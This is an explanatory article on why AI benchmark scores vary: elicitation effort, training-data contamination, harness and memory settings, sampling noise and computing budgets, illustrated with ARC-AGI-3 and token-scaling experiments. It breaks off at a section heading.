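# Elicitation and benchmark contamination as sources of error in AI capability measurements

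## What does a capability score measure, and what can shift it?

A capability score is a number that summarises how well an AI model did on a test. For language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, the test is usually a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers. Developers publish benchmark scores with new models, buyers use them to compare products, and safety teams use them to judge whether a model could help somebody mount a cyberattack or build a biological weapon. Testing methods have not kept up with these uses. In January 2026, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a notice from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), still described consistent practices for valid and reproducible AI testing as "only beginning to emerge".

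The same model can get quite different scores on the same benchmark. Some of this variation is due to chance. Much of the rest depends on how hard the tester worked to bring out the model's abilities (elicitation) and whether the model had already been exposed to the test material (contamination).

### How a test produces a number

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, treats a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent some phenomenon. Its example is GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics word problems. The phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give a short answer to each problem, and the metric is exact match, which counts an answer as correct only if it matches the reference answer. Each problem is called an item, and whatever marks the answers is called the grader. Exact matching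 does at least part of the marking in 81% of the benchmarks in the review, another language model judges answers in 17%, and people rate them in 13%.

The harness is the software between the test items and the model. It gives the model its instructions, tools and memory, and collects its answers. For a quiz question, it may do little more than paste the text into a template. It does far more for an agent, which is a model that uses tools to work through a task in many steps. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by Claude's developer Anthropic, distinguishes the evaluation harness, which runs and grades the tasks, from the agent harness (or scaffold), which lets the model act. "Harness" alone is commonly used for both. Anthropic points out that anyone who tests an agent is testing the model and its harness together.

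SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming benchmark, has 500 items from 12 Python projects. Each item is an issue filed on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A program called the harness gives the model the issue and the project's code, and the model edits the files until it finishes or exhausts its token budget, the maximum amount of text it may read and write on one task. The grader then runs the project's own tests. An item counts as solved if the edit makes the failing tests pass and breaks none of the others. With one attempt per item, the score is the share of items solved, so solving 350 of the 500 gives 70%. A tester who allows several attempts may instead report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. This can be much higher than the single-attempt score. If a model has a 50% chance of solving an item on each independent attempt, its pass@3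 on that item is 87.5%.

### The ability behind the score

We cannot measure a model's ability directly, as we can a person's height. *Quantifying construct validity* uses the social science term "construct" for such quantities.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) treats a capability as a construct, a theoretical quantity that testers can measure only through its effects. Scores on two tests of the same construct should correlate more strongly with each other than with scores on tests of something else. If scores on two mathematics benchmarks, MATH and FrontierMath, correlated no more strongly with each other than with scores on a geography quiz, testers would have little reason to treat mathematical ability as a separate capability.

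A score is evidence of an ability, and inferring the ability from it requires some account of what that ability is. Jo and Wilson (2025) make this point in *Position*, a paper on theories of capability, using MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. One question on the test may draw on factual recall, command of language and several kinds of reasoning at once, so a higher score does not show which of them improved.

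*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) identifies two risks in any such test. The test can miss part of the construct, or irrelevant factors can affect the result. Bean and colleagues give an example of each. AIME is a mathematics competition without calculators, so its problems use numbers that suit mental arithmetic, and success on a benchmark that reuses them would not predict success with larger numbers. And 21% of the benchmarks in their review require a particular output format, which some models find hard to follow. Better test design can reduce both problems, but it cannot determine how much help the model should get during the test, because that depends on what the tester wants to know.

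### The most a model can do, and what it does in ordinary use

Elicitation is everything a tester does after training to bring out a model's abilities in a test, through prompts, tools, settings, computing budget and fine-tuning (further training on selected examples). The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes techniques such as prompting the model to break a task into parts, giving it access to a command line, and generating several answers and keeping the best. The institute says the gains can be comparable to those from a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute.

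How much elicitation a test should include depends on what the test is meant to measure. One legitimate aim is to measure the most the model can do under strong effort. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework v2*, which sets out how the company decides what safeguards a model needs, calls for tests of the full capability that an adversary could extract. OpenAI therefore tests with the highest-capability settings, the best available scaffolds and a version of the model that almost never refuses dangerous requests. If it plans to release the model's weights (the numbers produced by training), the tests should also include fine-tuning, since outsiders could then fine-tune the model themselves. Even so, OpenAI regards any one-time result as a lower bound, because elicitation techniques keep improving.

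A score can also legitimately measure what the model does in ordinary use. A firm that wants an assistant for its customers has little interest in what specialists could get out of the model over several weeks. For such cases, *Best Practice*, guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (a group of nine countries and the European Union), recommends prompts, interaction styles and tasks that approximate real use. Elicitation still matters here, but evaluators have to keep it at a realistic level.

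Elicitation can also aim at intermediate targets. Malicious users differ in skill, subject knowledge and computing resources, and the AI Security Institute uses elicitation experiments to work out what different kinds of actor could obtain. The EU's code of practice for AI developers combines the two main targets. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), it requires elicitation that matches both the capabilities of potential misusers and the model's expected use.

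Whether a tester has put in too little effort depends on what the score is meant to estimate. Suppose a model solves 40% of a set of hacking tasks with a plain prompt, and 65% with good tools and a carefully developed prompt. As an estimate of what a determined attacker could achieve, 40% is at least 25 points too low. As an estimate of what a casual user would get, 40% may be exactly right, and 65% would be misleading. The elicitation shortfall is the gap between the score a tester obtained and the score that a specified, stronger level of effort would have produced.

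### When prior access becomes contamination

*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) describes two students who both score 92% on an exam. One reasoned through every question and the other had seen the answer key, a difference their marks don't show.

A language model learns from a training corpus, a large collection of text and other data. Much of it comes from the public web, where many benchmarks are also available. Exposure occurs when information about test items or their answers reaches the model, during either training or the test. Exposure becomes contamination when it lets the model score through something other than the ability the test is meant to measure. Inflation is the part of the score that comes from contamination.

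Whether exposure counts as contamination thus depends on what the tester claims to measure. Suppose an item asks which gene causes a disease, and the model's training data include the paper that reported the discovery. If the item tests biomedical knowledge, that exposure is legitimate, just as it would be for a student who had read the paper. If the item is supposed to test whether the model can predict the gene from older evidence, the exposure makes the item invalid. Angulo and colleagues use a case of this kind to show that a newly written question can still be contaminated if the model learned the answer in training.

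### A formula for the errors

A simple sum keeps track of these influences:

**S = T − u + k + e**

S is the score. T is the target ability, which is the score the model would earn, at the level of effort the tester has specified, over the whole range of similar items it has never seen. The elicitation shortfall is u, the inflation is k, and e is sampling noise, the chance variation in which items the test contains and how the model answers them. All five are in percentage points.

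The formula builds on classical test theory, which dates from the early twentieth century and treats an observed score as a true score plus random error that averages to zero. Jo and Wilson argue that this is too simple for AI systems, whose results also shift systematically with the phrasing of a question, the sampling settings and the surrounding instructions, so they add a term for each. The version here instead groups the systematic shifts by cause, so that each usually has a known direction.

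If T is 70, the tester's weak harness lowers the score by 12 points, leaked items raise it by 6, and luck adds 1, the score is 65. If the harness had lowered it by only 6, the two biases would have cancelled by coincidence and the score would have differed from T only by luck, so a plausible score is poor evidence that its errors are small.

The signs matter because a safety team that overlooks a large u may miss a dangerous ability, while a buyer who overlooks a large k may pay for an ability the model lacks.

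The sum is an accounting aid, not a law of how models behave. Its four components can interact, and a single score is not enough to separate them. Web access may help an agent solve a task honestly, which lowers u, and may also lead it to a page with the answers, which raises k. A model can give a memorised answer without clever prompting, so contamination can make the shortfall look smaller on the items it affects. Some errors are hard to classify. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns testers against refining their prompts on the items they use for the final result, and counts this among the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. Such refinement looks like an effort to reduce u, but some of the gain may hold only for those items, and that part inflates the score.

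### Why a longer test does not remove bias

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items of a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population of questions. If every answer is either right or wrong, the standard error of a score S on n items is √(S(1 − S)/n), with S written as a fraction. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times the standard error. For a score of 70% on 100 items, the standard error is about 4.6 percentage points and the margin is about 9 points. On 10,000 items, the margin falls to about 0.9 points.

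Neither u nor k shrinks with n in this way. Suppose a model's true ability is 64%, but it scores 70% because contamination adds 6 points. With 100 items, the 95% interval runs from about 61% to 79%, which includes the true value. With 10,000 items of the same kind, the interval narrows around the wrong value, running from 69.1% to 70.9%, and excludes the true one. If the score were 6 points too low instead, the longer test's interval would also exclude the true value.

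Repeated attempts at each item average out the randomness in the model's answers but not in the choice of items. In a worked example by Miller, where difficulty is spread evenly across the questions, even unlimited repetition removes only two thirds of the variance. Repetition also can't correct the shortfall from a weak harness if every attempt uses that harness.

Extra items reduce noise less when they resemble one another. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested this on GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that generates many variants of each mathematics problem from a template. With 100 problems from 100 different templates, the score's standard deviation across draws was 2.7 points. With 100 problems made up of ten variants from each of ten templates, it was 9.2 points. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, found that the usual formula tends to understate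 uncertainty on benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred items, often badly, so the 9-point margin above is at best a rough guide.

The right margin of error also depends on what the score is meant to measure. NIST's *New Report*, a notice about the institute's statistical guidance, distinguishes accuracy on the fixed set of questions in a benchmark from accuracy across the broader universe of similar questions. The second has a wider margin because it also accounts for chance in which questions were included in the benchmark. Two models can therefore differ clearly on the benchmark while the evidence that they differ beyond it is weak. T in the formula refers to the broader universe, which is what most readers of a score care about.

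Only 16% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, although noise is the easiest of the three errors to estimate. A tester can usually work out its likely size from the answers already collected. To estimate u, the tester has to run the model again with more effort. To estimate k, the tester has to find out how the model does on comparable items it has not been exposed to.

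## How much do prompts, tools and tuning change a score?

Poor elicitation can lower a score by a couple of points or by most of the scale. Rewording a benchmark's questions usually has little effect on a model's average score, though it changes which questions the model gets right. Changing what the harness keeps in a model's memory can affect the score far more. On one set of puzzle games, the same model scored 13%, 38% and 95% under three harnesses.

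### Wording and answer format

A language model generates each piece of its answer based on all the text before it, so two questions with the same meaning can lead to different answers. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide*, measured how often this happens. They had a model paraphrase questions from six benchmarks and kept only the paraphrases that other models judged equivalent to the original. Human annotators agreed with this filtering on 97–98% of the pairs they checked. They tested about twenty models on each benchmark, with at least five wordings of every question.

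In the study, a question's accessibility, A, is the share of its wordings that a model answers correctly. If a model is right on six of eight wordings, A is 0.75. A question is reliable when A is 1, absent when A is 0, and brittle in between. The values of A across a benchmark make up the model's accessibility profile.

For the median model, 55% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, were brittle. The share was 37% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and 20–24% on two mathematics sets (GSM8K and one other) and a test of tool calls. It was only 6% on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, because every model failed most of its questions in every wording.

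These shares overstate the effect on an average score, because gains on some questions offset losses on others. The models ranked in almost the same order by accuracy on the original wording as by average accuracy over all wordings, with rank correlations of 0.90 to 0.99.

The profile matters more when a user can retry, or can't tolerate a failure. Suppose model A answers half the questions correctly in every wording, and model B answers every question correctly in half its wordings. Both average 50%. If one success in five randomly chosen wordings is enough, model A still scores 50%, while model B scores 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%. If all five must succeed, model B drops to 0.5⁵, or about 3%. Faghih and colleagues compared 118 pairs of real models with nearly equal averages, and the two measures disagreed about which model was better in about half of the pairs.

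Changing the wording also had an effect beyond chance variation between attempts. With five attempts at a question, using five different wordings made at least one success 1.1 to 9.7 percentage points more likely than using one wording five times. A tester who only repeats a single prompt will therefore miss some of what the model can do.

Most of the models in the study were small or fairly old, so the brittle shares may not apply to current frontier models. But agents show the same weakness in Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), which draws on more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 models. The agents often coped with server timeouts but could fail when somebody rephrased an instruction.

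Layout can matter even when the words stay the same. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2024) varied only spacing, capital letters, separators and similar features, and found score differences of up to 76 points for Llama-2-13B. That was an extreme case with a weak model, but any model can lose points if it puts the answer somewhere other than where the grader checks.

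### Worked examples and step-by-step reasoning

Worked examples in a prompt show the model what kind of answer the tester wants. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, tested this on OpenAI's GPT-3 using LAMBADA, a test in which the model supplies the last word of a passage. GPT-3 scored 76.2% with no examples and 86.4% with several, which used a fill-in-the-blank layout to signal that exactly one word was missing. A single example lowered the score to 72.5%, perhaps because one wasn't enough to establish the pattern.

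Step-by-step reasoning also helps, because a model that writes out intermediate results can use them later instead of having to produce the answer straight away. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave Google's PaLM model eight example problems before each GSM8K problem. PaLM solved about 18% of the GSM8K problems when the examples showed only the answers, and 57% when they also showed the reasoning.

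Developers now train many models to reason this way unprompted, and testers often control it with a setting. Turning it on doesn't help on every benchmark. Faghih and colleagues compared six sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 model with reasoning on and off. On GSM8K, reasoning made 20% of the questions more accessible and 7% less so. On MMLU, it lowered average accuracy by 3 points and the share of questions answered correctly in every wording by 10.9 points.

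### Tools, fine-tuning and refusals

A model that can run code doesn't have to do long calculations in text, and it can check a guess before answering. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 92.7% on the 2025 AIME without tools and 99.5% with a Python interpreter, according to the company's April 2025 announcement. The AIME bans calculators, so the higher score includes help that the competition was designed to exclude. That score is still more useful to someone who will give the model an interpreter.

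Fine-tuning on a modest number of examples can teach a model the answer format and lead it to apply knowledge that prompts rarely bring out. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, fine-tuned older and newer models on the same practice material before testing them on MMLU and GSM8K. This largely erased the lead that newer models had over older ones trained with similar compute. Much of that lead apparently came from the newer models' extra practice at that type of question.

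Refusals lower a score because a grader normally counts them as failures, even if the model could have answered. Suppose safeguards block 30% of the items in a biology test, and the model would have solved 60% of the blocked items. The refusals then lower its score by 18 points. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science accepts that testers who want to measure the upper limit of an ability may have to adjust their prompts over several runs to reduce refusals. It asks them to document each change and its effect.

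Outside testers are limited in what they can achieve with prompts, and may need the developer's help. When METR (2026), an independent evaluation organisation, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI supplied the final model and a "railfree" version, apparently one without the usual safeguards. OpenAI also supplied a guide to setting up Codex, its harness for programming agents.

### ARC-AGI-3 under different harnesses

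ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small turn-based games from the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit. The model sees a 64×64 grid of coloured cells and a list of legal actions, and has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. The score depends on how many actions it needs on each level compared with a human baseline. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* defines that baseline as the median among people who completed the level, from a pool of about 500 members of the public. A score of 100% means that the model finished every level at least as efficiently as the baseline. Anyone can play the 25 public games, while official scores for leading models come from a semi-private set.

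A game can run to hundreds of moves, so performance depends heavily on what the model retains. GPT-5.6 Sol writes private reasoning before it acts. ARC Prize's harness discarded that reasoning after every move, leaving only a record of past moves and some brief notes. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest messages. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the model therefore had to interpret the game afresh at each turn and, in long games, lost the record of its early moves.

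OpenAI then turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. Retained reasoning keeps the model's private reasoning in the conversation, and compaction summarises old material instead of deleting it. Together they raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it produced about a sixth as much output. Both settings are part of how a provider serves its model, and a tester who connects through an older interface can miss them.

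A harness built for the games produced a much larger gain. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had the model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what had happened so far, and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games this way. The team reran every game that scored below 80, using a higher reasoning setting, and kept the better result, so the figure includes some benefit from second tries.

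The effects of the harness and of tuning can be hard to separate in a top result. In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) ran the downloadable model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next inside Codex. The agents kept files of confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable scripts. Frieder removed parts of the model and stored others at lower precision to fit the hardware, and used extra training to limit the damage. One of the two selected entries also used fine-tuned weights. Frieder attributes the system's best score on the competition's public leaderboard, 75.56%, to a combination of many choices.

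Serving a model also adds some noise. Faghih and colleagues sent models the same wording repeatedly with random sampling turned off, and between 0.2% and 4.9% of repeat runs still differed in whether the answer was correct.

ARC Prize ran the cleanest comparison itself when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Its Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and lets it carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. Its Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own memory features. For Astra, those were retained reasoning, in a form that ARC Prize can't read, and compaction. ARC Prize tested the model at six levels of reasoning effort:

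| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The effect of one setting depends on the others. Changing the reasoning effort moved the score by up to 45 points under the Standard harness and by about 3 under the Provider Adapter. The better results were also cheaper. The run that scored 99.9% cost about $19,000, and the one that scored 62.7% cost about $26,000. ARC Prize uses a single run for each score, so the small differences among the adapter results may be due to chance. Oddly, though, under the Standard harness the model did much better with no reasoning than with a little.

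The same split appeared with GPT-6.2 Astra in November. ARC Prize's *Results* list the model at 100%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that this score came from the Provider Adapter and that the model scored 70.3% under the Standard harness. The model and the games were the same, so most of the 29.7-point gap must come from how the two harnesses handle the model's memory.

Readers can easily mistake a change of harness for progress between models. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave the 99.9% score. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* contrasts it with the 62.7% that Astra scored on the Standard harness. The lower score is the one to compare with GPT-5.6 Sol's official 7.8%, because neither run used retained reasoning or compaction. That comparison shows an improvement of about 55 points, while using the 99.9% score would show about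 92.

ARC Prize also tested Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, where it could run code. Astra built map readers, search programs and planners, including maze_solver.py for a maze game. The human players had no such tools, so ARC Prize treats those results as the joint performance of the model and its software.

### What elicitation is worth in training compute

Ten points on one benchmark may be much harder to gain than ten on another, so it is hard to tell which elicitation methods matter most. In *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain, which is the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to match the improvement from a method. If a model with a new prompting method matches an unaided model that took ten times as much compute to train,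 the method's gain is 10.

The review covered prompting, tools, scaffolds, ways of choosing among several answers, and fine-tuning on generated data. Most of the techniques improved performance as much as a more than fivefold increase in training compute would, and some as much as a more than twentyfold increase. The AI Security Institute's range of five to twenty times very likely comes from this review. If so, the range is slightly misleading, because some techniques exceeded twenty times.

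Davidson and colleagues based their estimates on published results rather than their own experiments, and people who publish a technique tend to test it on tasks that suit it. The gain from a technique also varies by task. A web browser helps a lot with obscure trivia but very little with mental arithmetic, so no single factor describes its effect. Testers can't safely multiply the gains from several techniques, since two of them may fix the same weakness. The estimates also describe models from 2023 or earlier, and an instruction to reason step by step helps a model much less if it already does so.

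### One setup for every model, or the best for each?

Elicitation can decide which model comes first. In December 2023 Google announced that its Gemini Ultra model had scored 90.0% on MMLU, ahead of 86.4% for OpenAI's GPT-4. The two scores came from different methods. GPT-4 had received five worked examples and answered once. Gemini Ultra had generated 32 chains of reasoning for each question. If enough of them agreed, the majority answer counted, and otherwise the model's single most likely answer without reasoning did. Google's technical report also gave like-for-like figures:

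| Method | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Five worked examples | 83.7% | 86.4% |
| 32 chains of reasoning, with fallback | 90.0% | 87.3% |

Each row uses the same method for both models, but a different model scores higher in each. The second method suited Google's Gemini Ultra particularly well. Majority voting over the 32 chains alone raised its score only from 84.0% to 85.0%, and the fallback rule added the other five points. GPT-4's entire gain came from the vote.

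A similar reversal occurred on ARC-AGI-3 in 2026. Faisal reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led on the Standard harness with 81.2%, followed by GPT-6.2 Astra with 70.3% and Google's Gemini 4 Argon with 49.8%. With the Provider Adapter, GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% and Gemini 4 Argon 97.5%. ARC Prize lists Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7%, presumably also with the adapter, which would put it second.

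The argument for testing every model with one setup is that it keeps the tester's effort out of the comparison. ARC Prize objects to ranking models by scores that developers or third parties report, because their prompting methods differ too much. A minimal harness also prevents a developer from writing the solution strategy into the software and crediting it to the model. And it can separate models that score near the maximum with better setups, where three scores between 97% and 100% give little indication of which model is best. ARC Prize also has a reason specific to its aims, which is that it thinks an artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under the Standard harness.

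OpenAI argues for testing models in their best setup because it trains them to work with access to their earlier reasoning, which they have in ChatGPT and Codex. A harness that removes this reasoning tests them under conditions that few customers would choose. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science says more generally that a prompt that works badly for a model reveals little about what the model could do with a suitable one.

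The formula from the previous section helps here. If contamination and noise are negligible, the difference between the scores of models A and B is:

**S_A − S_B = (T_A − T_B) − (u_A − u_B)**

An identical setup compares two models' abilities fairly only if the shortfalls u_A and u_B are equal. On ARC-AGI-3 they differed widely. If the Provider Adapter is taken as the stronger level of effort, GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 30 points lower with the Standard harness than with the adapter, Gemini 4 Argon about 48 points lower, and Claude Fable 5.2 probably 16 or 17 points lower.

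Even when testers choose the best setup they can find for each model, one model's score may still fall further short of its full capability than another's. Developers know their own models well and have little reason to work as hard on a competitor's. An independent tester may have more experience with one company's tools.

François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, proposed excluding harnesses that are built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He would allow general settings that are open to every customer, even if they differ between providers, "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported". This rule would allow OpenAI's two settings and exclude a harness designed around the games.

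This rule seems sensible for a public leaderboard, but it would be too strict for a safety team, because an attacker can build a specialised harness. A researcher studying how well models manage their own notes has good reason to prefer the Standard harness. In all these cases, every model should be marked the same way, as the International Network recommends, even where the prompts and settings differ.

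## How much does the computing budget change a score?

Testers usually cap the number of tokens a model can use on a task, though some limit time, money or steps instead. A model that reaches the cap fails the task even if it was making progress. Raising the cap adds more than ten points on some benchmarks and almost nothing on others.

Much of the evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's *More compute, more capability* distinguishes two ways to use extra computation. Serial computation gives the model one longer attempt, in which it can explore, check its work and fix mistakes. Parallel computation gives it several shorter attempts, any of which may succeed.

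### Several separate attempts

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a second attempt at an item can take a different course from the first. The simplest way to calculate pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts, is to assume that the attempts are independent and that each has the same chance p of success. (This k is a number of attempts, not the inflation in the earlier formula.) All k attempts then fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so:

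**pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ**

Suppose a model's chance p of solving an item on a single try is 5%. The chance of 20 failures in a row is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so the chance of at least one success in 20 tries (pass@20) is about 64%.

Testers don't know p, so they estimate pass@k from more than k attempts. The standard estimate is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain at least one success. If a model succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts, 196 of the 252 groups of five contain a success, so the estimate of pass@5 is 78%. If no attempt succeeded, the estimate is zero, but *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) warns that the true probability may be higher. A tester who made 20 attempts at the item in the previous example would see no success 36% of the time.

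The formula also fails when attempts resemble one another, as they often do when the model gets the same prompt and its sampling settings allow little randomness. *UpSkill* (2026) roughly corrects for this by replacing k with k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ), where ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two attempts. If ρ is 0.2, 20 attempts are equivalent to about four independent ones, and the 64% falls to about 19%.

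A benchmark's average score can't be used as p either. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) defines pass@k for a benchmark as the average of the values for its individual items. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on software tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, never succeeded on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it solved each mixed task half the time, its average would be 50%, and the formula would give 97% for five attempts. The correct figure is about 66%, because retries don't help on the tasks it never solves.

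### One long attempt

A longer attempt lets a model keep progress that it would lose by starting again. *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?* (2026) points out that an unfinished attempt may already contain a workable strategy, which the model only needs more computation to carry out.

Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues found in *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* that the number of tokens an agent needs for a given task varies fairly little between runs, at least on a logarithmic scale. If a task takes around 5 million tokens, ten attempts of 1 million each will probably all fail, while one attempt of 10 million will probably succeed.

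The difference can be modest on shorter problems. In the competitive programming tests of *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026), a single answer used about 60,000 tokens and was right about 34% of the time. With 160,000 tokens, revising an answer raised the score to about 49%, and generating several answers in parallel raised it to 45%. The parallel method takes less time, and combining the two scored highest.

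### An experiment with much larger budgets

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured how the computing budget affects scores on seven benchmarks. Their main experiment tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 on five benchmarks in software, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge. The models were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6, and OpenAI's GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4. For the other two benchmarks, both in cybersecurity, the team reused AISI's results, which covered ten models on one and five on the other, including Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

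The main experiment allowed between 5 and 30 million tokens per run, depending on the benchmark. The cybersecurity tests had caps of 50 million and 100 million. These totals include input, output and reasoning tokens. Once a conversation passed 130,000 tokens, the harness used compaction to keep it within the model's context window.

Models could also submit up to 999 answers per run. After each answer, the harness prompted the model to refine it or try something substantially different. To avoid paying for repetition, the harness ended a run when another language model judged at least three submissions in a row to be equivalent.

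Each model attempted every task five times in each of two conditions. Without feedback, the harness confirmed to the model only that it had saved the answer. With "oracle" feedback, the harness reported whether the answer was correct, and the run stopped at the first fully correct answer. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark with partial credit, it reported the number of points earned instead. The cybersecurity tests used only the oracle condition.

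### Capability curves and plateaus

A single run with a high cap also shows what would have happened under lower ones. McFadyen and colleagues recorded how many tokens each run had used when it first reached its best result. If run i earned a final credit of sᵢ, and first earned it after κᵢ tokens, the average score at budget t is:

**S(t) = (1/N) × the sum of sᵢ over all runs with κᵢ ≤ t**

Suppose a model attempts a task in five runs (N = 5). Three succeed, after 0.4, 2 and 7 million tokens, and two fail. The success rate on the curve is 20% for a budget of 1 million tokens, 40% for 5 million and 60% for 10 million. The curve can never fall as the budget grows, because a run still counts as a success even if the model later replaces a correct answer with a wrong one.

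This method assumes that a model would have worked the same way under a lower cap. METR (2026), in a review of capability metrics, notes that agents may choose a different strategy if they know their budget, as a person would plan a day's work differently from a week's. It isn't clear how large this effect is.

To see whether a curve had levelled off, McFadyen and colleagues measured its slope over the last doubling of the budget:

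**g = (S(cap) − S(cap/2)) / log₁₀ 2**

The result, g, is in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. A value below 1 counted as a plateau. Since log₁₀ 2 is about 0.3, doubling the token budget at a plateau added less than about 0.3 points.

That standard is demanding for benchmarks of this size. TerminalBench had 86 command-line tasks, each run five times per condition, for a total of 430 runs per curve. Two successes in the second half of the budget were enough to keep a curve above the threshold, and one was enough on FrontierMath, which had only 12 tasks. A plateau is also specific to the harness, since better tools or a different way of dividing the budget might produce further gains.

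### Where the extra tokens helped

The table compares each benchmark's usual budget with the experiment's cap and shows the gain in score, averaged across models and both feedback conditions. Where published tests use a range of budgets, the top of that range is the starting point. The ± figures show how much the gain varied, apparently between models. Because the budgets grew by different factors, the last column gives the average gain per tenfold increase in budget.

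| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual budget (tokens) | Cap (tokens) | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench | 86 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 1.0 |
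| HealthBench (hard items) | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.1 |

Scores rose most on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions from many subjects. Results varied widely around both averages, and 12 mathematics problems are too few to give a precise figure. The newer models' training data may also have included some of the public FrontierMath problems.

The gain on TerminalBench looks small only because its usual budget was already close to the cap. Relative to the tokens added, the score rose almost as steeply as on FrontierMath, and all six models were still improving at 10 million tokens. On HealthBench, by contrast, every model levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. AISI suggests that extra computation helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code, and helps little where feedback is weak or absent.

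On AISI's suite of 71 short hacking tasks, all ten models' scores were still rising at a budget of 50 million tokens. The other cybersecurity test, The Last Ones, is a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Three of the five models' scores on it were still rising at 100 million tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score had levelled off, probably because the model had reached the limit of its ability. Mythos Preview's score had also levelled off, but at a high level.

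AISI also reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro by about 25%. This is compatible with the small gains in the table, because those are measured from 7.3 million and 16 million tokens, after most of that improvement had already happened. The starting point for TerminalBench is debatable, because the benchmark limits time rather than tokens, and its limits vary from ten minutes to more than three hours. McFadyen and colleagues converted these limits to a range of roughly 0.9 to 7.3 million tokens and measured the gain from the top of that range.

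AISI doesn't state whether its 25% gain on the software benchmarks means percentage points or a relative increase. A relative increase seems more likely, because AISI reports a gain of about 22% for mathematics and academic questions, and FrontierMath's rise of 11.7 points, to an average of 62.5%, is a relative gain of 23%. If so, scores on the software benchmarks rose by about 13 points.

### More answers or more runs

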